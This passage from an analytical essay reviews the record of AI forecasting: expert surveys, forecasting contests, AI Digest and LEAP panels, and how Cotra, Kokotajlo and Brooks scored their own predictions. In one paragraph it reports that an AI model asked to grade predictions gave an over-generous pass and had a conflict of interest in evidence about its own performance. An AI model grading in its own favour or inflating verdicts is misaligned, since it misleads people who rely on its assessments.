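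The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give a 50% chance to the automation of all occupations until 2098, 56 years later. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably take over every occupation, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Anyone who grades the survey in 2042 will therefore need to say which answer they are grading.

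For its latest survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The leading AI companies now publish less at these venues, so the sample probably underrepresents their researchers, who know the most about next year's models.

### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

Graders can disagree about whether AI has met a survey milestone such as "write a good essay". Jacob Steinhardt avoided most of this problem in 2021 by asking about benchmark scores. His research group paid for forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters under a proper scoring rule. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over four deadlines on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

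Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. A third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what people are doing with objects in short videos. The fourth measured robustness by having a system classify small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection that an adversary had altered slightly to fool it.

For June 2022, the Hypermind forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH, and the outcome was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the outcome was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Their forecast of 73.0% on the video benchmark was somewhat too low, and their forecast of 70.4% on the altered pictures was somewhat too high, but both outcomes fell within the range they had considered plausible.

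Google published the 50.3% score on MATH, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters still underestimated progress, since they gave almost no chance to a score above 20% and Google's researchers had built Minerva before they announced it. But the size of a miss on a single question can depend heavily on the exact deadline.

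Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, who took part, said later that even without the limit, the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, without that limit. AI's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety's forecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would still score below 50% four years later.

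The forecasters had little to extrapolate from, since researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by then. A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested that a better starting point was how quickly scores on earlier benchmarks had risen after their release. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew of a few such cases would still have guessed well below 50% for MATH, but would probably have given a much wider interval.

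In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June. He slightly overestimated the MATH result, which was 69.6% and fell at his 41st percentile, and slightly underestimated the MMLU result, which was 86.4% and fell at his 66th. Metaculus forecasters gave similar answers on the same day, and Steinhardt thought theirs were a little better. Hypermind's MATH forecast was good, but its median for MMLU was around 72.5%, and the outcome was again far outside the distribution.

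The paper with the winning MATH score also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but that method's training data broke the contest's rules. If the higher score had counted, Steinhardt would probably have been too cautious on both benchmarks. He warned that his record rested on only two outcomes, and he doesn't appear to have published a similar review of the forecasts for 2024 and 2025.

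### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader contest between June and October 2022, described in its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

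By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the AI outcomes surprised both groups. One was that AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Another was a result on QuALITY, which tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

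| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Mean | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did clearly better, but they gave what happened only a 25% chance, so they didn't foresee it. The four outcomes are also closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, because they all depended on language models improving faster than people expected.

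The superforecasters erred partly because they missed recent results. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts in the later stages, after some participants had cited Steinhardt's results as a warning.

Discussion didn't always improve the forecasts, however. When the organisers asked what the most expensive AI training run would cost in 2030, experts started with much higher figures than superforecasters. Experts then lowered their figures, while superforecasters raised theirs only a little, and the groups finished at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Within six months of the tournament's close, Sam Altman said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The question won't resolve for years, but the experts' initial figures now look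 more accurate than their final ones.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Experts' larger errors on climate technology offset some of their advantage on AI. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50.

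This may be because the experts understood AI better, or because they expected every new technology to move quickly, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for carbon capture. The resolved questions can't distinguish these explanations, because the AI surprises were all cases of faster progress than expected. A question about an AI technology that badly disappointed people would have helped to tell them apart.

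Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which favours simple rules. These results combine all subjects, and the no-change rule would have done terribly on some of them, such as MATH.

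The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation, so the tournament supports asking many people and taking the median. There is weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that it beat extending the past trend, which would have done about as well.

The Institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with those views. More questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

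### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 421 people who forecast 2025 for AI Digest were far from typical of the field. Most of them found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the AI Impacts respondents of the same winter gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Three-quarters of the AI Digest group saw a more than 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

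The table compares their median forecasts with what happened. The last column shows the median predicted rise as a percentage of the actual rise, so 100% would be a perfect forecast and a lower figure means progress was faster than expected. All the starting values come from before OpenAI announced o3.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
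| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | about 660% |

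This is a good result on benchmarks. Scores on all five changed a lot, so a forecast of no change would have been far off, and the median forecast got the direction right each time. It was also far more accurate than the Hypermind forecast for MATH in 2022.

The near-perfect result on FrontierMath was partly luck, though. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The median of all the forecasts together was within a point of the outcome. If AI Digest had opened its survey a month later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

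Among the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Some forecasters argued that its tasks were very hard but didn't consider how quickly scores had been rising. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected scores to climb quickly towards 90% because companies were optimising their models for it. That argument was sensible, but scores reached only about 81%.

The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Revenue reached almost twice the median forecast, and even people who expected machines to surpass humans within five years underestimated it. The out-of-date starting figure explains only some of the gap. Many of those who explained their reasoning assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, which is much too low because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

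Forecasters overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. Some predicted that job losses or fears about safety would make Americans far more worried, but the share who named technology as the country's most important problem rose by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%, which seems likely because it is hard to have a considered opinion about the difference between 0.4% and 0.6%.

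The table covers five benchmark scores, which tend to rise together, and two unrelated social quantities. That is too little evidence to conclude that these forecasters understand benchmarks but not the wider world. Epoch AI suggests that they did better on benchmarks because they had more good data to extrapolate from. Regular public figures on revenue and the use of AI would help to test this explanation.

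### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, have only begun to resolve. The panel consists of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, AI company employees, and superforecasters. The Institute also surveys members of the public. It does not appear to have published a report on the panel's overall accuracy, but two of the panel's short-range forecasts already allow a partial check.

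In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The benchmark's maintainers sometimes change the problems and later scores may be lower, but the Institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or more.

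The miss is smaller than it sounds, because the section had only 15 problems. A reader of the Institute's report pointed out that the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and that they had solved three different problems between them. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the miss so far is three problems. In a set this small, a model that could solve a third of all such problems in the long run might easily solve two or eight. The experts' forecast was too low, but this one result is weak evidence of how much they underestimate AI at programming in general.

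The other forecast was for METR's time horizon at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. While the survey was open that spring, the record rose from 1.5 hours to 3 hours and 6 minutes, set by an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two, with nearly eight months left in the year.

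The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours almost exactly matches the trend in METR's first long-run estimate, published in 2025, which had time horizons doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in late April would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. Doubling every four months would bring it to about 6.4 hours. The panel therefore seems to have expected the pace to return to its long-run average. The question resolves on 31 December 2026, and one more strong model before then would make the forecast too low.

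The AI Digest survey for 2026 resolves on the same date and, according to the AI Futures Project, again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. Its results should be more informative than the 2025 results because they will add a second year of a similar exercise.

### Better forecasts, or different forecasters?

Forecasters did badly on MATH and MMLU in 2022 and quite well on five benchmarks in 2025, which might mean that they learned from their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* draws a similar conclusion about machine-learning researchers, saying that their calibration had improved by the second year of Steinhardt's contest.

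Hardly any researcher had recorded a forecast in the first year. Steinhardt had written that the Hypermind forecast for MATH seemed aggressive to him, which suggests what he expected but isn't a probability. He based his low opinion of other experts' foresight on hallway conversations. The experts he praised a year later had written down probability distributions, in some cases for a small reward. They may have learned something during that year, or just thought harder because someone was going to check their forecasts. Steinhardt also suspected that experts who bother to register a forecast are more likely than others to be right.

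Separating these explanations would require asking the same people the same kind of question in different years. Hypermind's forecasts come closest to this, and the results are mixed. Its MMLU forecast was 11 points too low in 2022 and about 14 points too low in 2023, while its MATH forecast went from very poor to good. The forecasters may have differed between the two years, and some of the 2023 forecasts may have been old ones that nobody had updated.

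There is better evidence that the choice of forecasters matters. In the summer of 2022, people on Metaculus and Hypermind predicted what the MMLU score would be on the same date, and only the Metaculus forecast was close. In the Institute's tournament, experts gave the four surprising AI outcomes two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. In each comparison, both groups answered roughly the same questions in roughly the same period, so the difference must come mainly from the people or from how they gave their answers.

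In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly worse than those who expected it later, according to Epoch AI's analysis. Their mean score was −0.014, against +0.059 for the others, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). This is only a partial test, but it doesn't support the explanation that the survey did well because it attracted people who expect fast progress, in a year when progress was fast.

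This is only weak evidence against the suspicion. Nine-tenths of the survey's participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so even most of the cautious ones expected it sooner than the typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey. Hardly anyone who thinks it is a century away took part, so nobody knows how accurate their forecasts would have been.

The questions also changed. In 2021 MATH was a new benchmark with a handful of results, and a single paper then raised the record by more than 40 points. By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen one benchmark after another go from nearly impossible to nearly solved, and the organisers gave them the current scores as a starting point. Even someone with no special talent would probably have done better on the later questions than on the earlier ones. A fair comparison would test forecasters against a simple rule, such as extending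 the trend, on each year's questions and check whether their lead over it had grown. The Institute made that comparison in its tournament, but the other four projects have no matching result.

LEAP's experts forecast LiveCodeBench Pro results at the end of 2025, after years of publicity about how badly people had underestimated AI on benchmarks, and their forecast was still too low. It gives no sign that forecasters in general have learned to expect faster progress. Superforecasters do seem to expect more of AI than they used to. In the 2022 tournament they expected less than experts did, but in spring 2026 the median date that superforecasters on LEAP's panel gave for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years before the experts' date. Most of them may not have been in the tournament, though, so the shift could come from having different people on the panel.

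LEAP can improve on the earlier projects because 264 of its experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, nine months apart. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. This shows that the same people changed their opinions, but does not yet show whether they became more accurate. To measure accuracy, the Institute would need to ask them a similar set of one-year questions every year and score a trend line's forecasts on the same questions.

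## What have individuals learned from scoring their own AI predictions?

Three people have publicly scored their own predictions in enough detail for readers to see how each reacts when a forecast fails, which a group's median can't show. Ajeya Cotra, who looked for other researchers' forecasts in 2023 and found few, now works at METR and publishes her own. Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, writes stories about how AI will develop and later compares them with what happened. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT, has reviewed the same list of predictions every year since 2018. Cotra and Kokotajlo think AI may transform the world within a few years, while Brooks thinks most people expect new technology far too soon.

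### Ajeya Cotra

Cotra took part in the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024 and reviewed her answers on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a much higher score about a week after she answered. She had predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion.

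People usually accuse forecasters of the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be. Cotra felt that she had made those mistakes in earlier years, but said "I didn't register clear predictions so it's hard to say". She and Piper had found the same problem with everyone else's past views.

She first attributed the revenue miss to confusing annualised revenue with full-year revenue. She had indeed misunderstood the question, and full-year revenue was very close to the $17 billion she had predicted, so she could have concluded that she had given the right answer to the wrong question. But then she realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, in which case the misunderstanding made no difference. The starting figure was out of date, and the same growth from the corrected one would have given about $24 billion,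 which is still too low but much closer. She was reconstructing her reasoning a year later, though, and a sentence written at the time would have been better evidence.

Cotra's median forecast for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The record when she made the forecast was 4 hours and 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she added a few hours because recent growth might have been faster. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In March, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

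The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. These results are good evidence that AI was ahead of her forecast. However, METR can't reliably measure up to 24 hours, so nobody may ever be able to score that forecast properly, and the 100-hour guess will be even harder to check.

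Her revenue forecast for 2026 is inconsistent. She gave a median of $110 billion and described it as roughly a fivefold increase, like the one in 2025. But five times $30.5 billion is about $150 billion, and $110 billion is only 3.6 times as much. A grader should use $110 billion because that is the number she registered.

Cotra also made predictions about an easier and a harder achievement in each of five kinds of task. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of reaching each easier achievement by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of reaching each harder one. The table shows how she judged them on 13 August, from Planned Obsolescence (2026).

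| | About 80% likely | Verdict | About 20% likely | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Not yet, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
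| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad prediction was easy to judge, because several AI systems got full marks in July. The prediction about a mathematics paper was much harder to judge. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software had verified, and Cotra decided that AI had beaten her prediction. When she said so on X, several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. She agreed that this made the result ambiguous, but felt that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit", because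 she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

Cotra's original wording was "From scratch, write a paper", which includes the writing. A strict grader would have said "not yet" based on the evidence she gave in August, and she noted that AI's writing might still be too poor by December. The grading affects her score because a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 if the answer is "yes" and 0.04 if it is "no".

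She had two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, do much of the grading, and their grades differed on the birthday party. Fable's assessment was that an AI had probably organised one without anybody publicising it, while Sol's was that this probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's assessment but left the question open, since an agent might be able to do it with more money and effort than anyone would spend on a child's party. Fable also graded the four-minute video as a pass at first, but when Cotra asked the models for the best examples, they could find only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Fable had a conflict of interest too, because its own playthrough of a Pokémon game, in about 50 hours, was part of the evidence for the first task.

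In January, Cotra set the target for one prediction as a win rate at Slay the Spire 2 comparable to a top player's. In August she described it as matching a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", which is easier. The change could have affected the verdict if the result had been closer, but the agents she looked at had lost all 21 of their games at a slightly raised difficulty level.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but that figure is hard to derive from the table. Her probabilities were for success by 31 December, so they don't show how many tasks she expected AI to manage by August. If AI was equally likely to achieve each task on any day of the forecast period, her probabilities implied about 3.7 successes by 13 August. She counted two, plus one probable and one in spirit, which is close to that number. If the chance of success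 rises during the year as models improve, her forecasts implied fewer successes by August, and progress was ahead of them. Her impression may well be right, but ten tasks are too few to establish it.

She was more cautious about her larger forecasts. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. In August she didn't think the early successes should automatically raise her probabilities of such extreme milestones. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at such tasks. That is a good reason for caution, but it also means that the list could never have provided much evidence about the question she cares about most.

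### Daniel Kokotajlo

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had foreseen the excitement and revenue of 2023 and the American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he put the restrictions in 2024 and they began in 2022. He had also written that by 2025 companies would care less about making models bigger than about having them work for longer before they answered, and few people in 2021 were making any of these predictions.

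He was wrong to expect the chip shortage to ease in 2024. He thought AI agents would develop from systems trained to play games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on programming, mathematics and web research instead. He also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet so far that American liberals and conservatives would use entirely separate technology.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He later said that its effect might be exactly as big as he had predicted without anyone realising, or might be negligible. If nobody can tell which, that part of the prediction can't be graded. He also said that his predictions about chip factories weren't quantitative enough to judge properly, though he thought he had overestimated how fast companies would build them.

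Kokotajlo's next story, *AI 2027*, written with Eli Lifland and others, came out in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence during 2027. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He adds that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, since vague statements are more likely to be true but less useful.

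A detailed story is very unlikely to come true in full. If it makes 20 independent claims that are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 1% (0.8^20). Such a story also follows a single path without giving each event a probability, so a grader can't give it a Brier score. The team therefore asks how fast the world is moving along that path.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated a pace of progress for each quantity in the AI 2027 story. If something takes six months in reality and three months in the story, its pace is 50%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%.

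The team then had to combine 15 such predictions. Their simple average is 75%, and their median is 84%. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so a simple average gives that subject almost half the weight. The team instead grouped the predictions into categories and combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, and it reported "roughly 65%". This choice was sensible, and it made the scenario look worse. Even so, someone else could use the same 15 predictions to defend any figure from 58% to 84%.

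The 65% figure is also easy to misread, because it measures the pace of progress relative to the scenario, not the share of the scenario that came true. One reader compared it with his own score of 75% to 80% for the scenario's "predictive validity", as if the two measured the same thing. But a higher percentage doesn't always mean a more accurate scenario, since progress at 150% of the predicted pace would also have differed from it. Averaging can hide large errors too, because one quantity at 150% and another at 50% average to 100%.

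The team reported two results for time horizons. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph it originally published, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace on a trajectory that the team's 2025 model actually produced. A strict grader would use the published graph, because readers never saw the other trajectory.

The most serious criticism of the average came from a critic in Second Thoughts (2026), a newsletter about AI, who argued that the most important part of the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, which forecasters call uplift. The team had graded the pace of uplift at only 17%, which the average obscures. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had overestimated uplift when they wrote the scenario. They now thought uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally believed it was in April, so it had grown roughly as predicted, but from a lower starting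 point.

The reply explains why 17% is a harsh figure, but it is only partly reassuring, because the team had misjudged the present, which should be easier to judge than the future. The scenario's conclusion also depends heavily on uplift, which Lifland conceded nobody can observe directly, and he called the team's figure for it an educated guess.

A reader of the same newsletter objected that AI 2027 is two stories, one in which AI progresses much as before until early 2027 and one in which it suddenly takes over most office work. If the scenario is accurate about the first, that doesn't mean it will be accurate about the second. Lifland expects some evidence to distinguish the two views before then, though perhaps nothing obvious. Kokotajlo accepted part of the point when Collier asked how much his record should persuade her, answering "not zero, but not infinite either" because AI 2027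 contains more technological transitions than the 2021 essay did.

The team judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some of these grades are generous. In a comment on the February post, a reader gave the claim that companies would update their models "frequently" only a B− or a B, because the story never defined the word. The same reader said that companies now seemed to release their best models within about a month, while the story had suggested a longer period of secret use. A team member agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. The team had noted that a long passage about how companies train models was already true at publication, which made it an easy prediction.

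In August the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%, using 75% as its working figure. Some of the rise from 65% to 75% may reflect a change in which predictions it counted rather than faster progress. The team dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. It also dropped some older predictions about computing power that had mostly been on pace, so not all the changes raised the estimate.

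The team called the story's mid-2026 section on China more of a miss, because there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. Its largest quantitative error was in forecasting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier even though the survey result hadn't changed. The measure may have been a poor one, but forecasters are much more likely to question a measure after they have scored badly on it.

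Unlike most graders, the team uses the result in its next forecast. In the story, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, about 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

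The effect on Kokotajlo's own forecast was tiny. He predicts when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of the year. In August, the 75% pace implied mid-2027, and he moved his forecast one month earlier to account for it. He relied much more on a mathematical model, which has no track record yet.

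### Rodney Brooks

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, when he would be 95. He uses three forms: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. He gives no probabilities, so nobody can measure his calibration, but he has not changed the original wording or dates.

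In his latest scorecard, from mid-2026, Brooks (2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*) says that 19 predictions are left. His tables contain 53 dates, since some predictions have more than one, so he has now judged 34. He colours each date to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, but doesn't add up the results. In January, Brooks (2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*) wrote that the predictions had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been a little too optimistic.

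Seven of the 34 verdicts were new in the mid-2026 card, and Brooks gave all of them before the deadline. By his own account, six predictions were right and one was wrong. He correctly predicted, for example, that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He wrongly predicted that space tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. Both companies in that business have stopped flying for now. Brooks introduces his two spaceflight verdicts by saying that events guarantee his predictions were correct, but a few paragraphs later he concedes that he was too optimistic about this one.

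As of 4 December 2026, none of the seven deadlines has passed, and three run to the end of 2027. In one of those three predictions, Brooks said that driverless taxis would not be operating in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks is very probably right that it won't reach 50 by the end of 2027, but his verdict remains a forecast until then.

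Most of Brooks's predictions were of a kind that is easy to get right. Of his 53 dates, 42 are for things he said wouldn't happen before a certain year or in his lifetime, and only ten are for things he said would happen by a certain year. (The other is just a year.) A "no earlier than" prediction counts as accurate even if the event never happens. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them as not wrong in 2032 and 2036. The State of AI Report says of its own predictions that forecasting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

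Brooks can fairly reply that many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic, and some took offence at his prediction about electric cars. He wrote several of the spaceflight predictions in response to much earlier dates given by the head of SpaceX. A prediction that something won't happen is informative when prominent people are promising that it will. The list would be better evidence of his skill if he had put their dates next to his own.

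Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis is the hardest to score. He predicted that no major US city would have a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited area, before 2032. Waymo's cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so the prediction looks clearly wrong, but Brooks replies that the cars depend on hidden human help. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers have left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars were waiting at dark signals for human confirmation that they blocked junctions.

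For such cases, Brooks has added a category called "hemming and hawing", in which something appears to have happened but companies haven't delivered what they promised. He says he wants to count his predictions in these cases as accurate. The 2032 prediction is probably in this category, since it isn't among the six dated predictions about cars that he counts as still open. But for the prediction about 50 cities, he decided to let Waymo's service qualify as driverless, even though this made his own prediction easier to refute. The same cars therefore seem to count as driverless for one prediction and not for the other. He could have settled both cases by specifying in 2018 whether cars with remote operators count as driverless.

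His verdict on language models also depends on a generous reading of his prediction, which was that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He counts large language models as a success, though he admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the thing would be. But language models are a form of deep learning, as he explains in his scorecard, so a strict grader could say that the next big thing hasn't arrived.

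After eight years of scoring himself, Brooks has started writing predictions that are harder to check. In 2025 he made five for the following decade, without dates for particular events. One is that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. When he makes new predictions, he reminds himself of a practical lesson from his first list. In 2018 he almost predicted when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about the subject.

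### Judging one's own close calls

Brooks and Kokotajlo both overestimated how quickly people would build physical things, but they drew different conclusions. Brooks thinks that large-scale deployment is inherently slow and that unexpected events usually delay it further. Kokotajlo used to believe that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical work takes, but when Collier suggested this to him, he said he now thought it was a myth. He argued that chip factories were only one case and that he had slightly underestimated how many people would use chatbots. Both men may be generalising from the questions they chose, since Brooks asked mostly about cars, robots and rockets, and Kokotajlo mostly about software.

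The way partly correct predictions are graded can affect a score as much as the choice of questions. The State of AI Report gives itself half a point for each one. Of its ten predictions from 2025, two were right, five were partly right and three were wrong, for a score of 45%. The score would have been 20% with no credit for the partly right predictions and 70% with full credit. Across all 69 predictions the report has graded, the equivalent scores are 48% and 67%.

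These three forecasters often didn't grade in their own favour. The AI Futures Project reported its less flattering average, Brooks loosened a rule in a way that could only lower his score, and Cotra was ready to concede the mathematics paper although she had given it only a 20% chance. Their judgement calls more often favoured their general views of AI than their scores. Conceding the mathematics paper made 2026 look like a year of faster progress than Cotra had expected, and refusing to count Waymo's cars as driverless supports Brooks's belief that technology arrives late. Three forecasters are too few to show that this bias is common. Brooks and Cotra could test for it by judging each other's close calls.

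## Do AI companies record what they expect before they build it?

Companies that train large AI models have good reason to predict how those models will turn out. Training runs are expensive, and a company can avoid wasting money if cheap experiments suggest that a large run will disappoint. Companies are also freer than their employees to publish what they expect, because the companies own the secrets. OpenAI recorded numerical predictions about GPT-4 before it had finished the model. Most of what AI companies have said publicly about future models since then is much harder to check.

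### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two sets of predictions. One was about the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. This is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so a lower loss is better.

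Loss usually falls smoothly as companies use more computing to train a model. OpenAI used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

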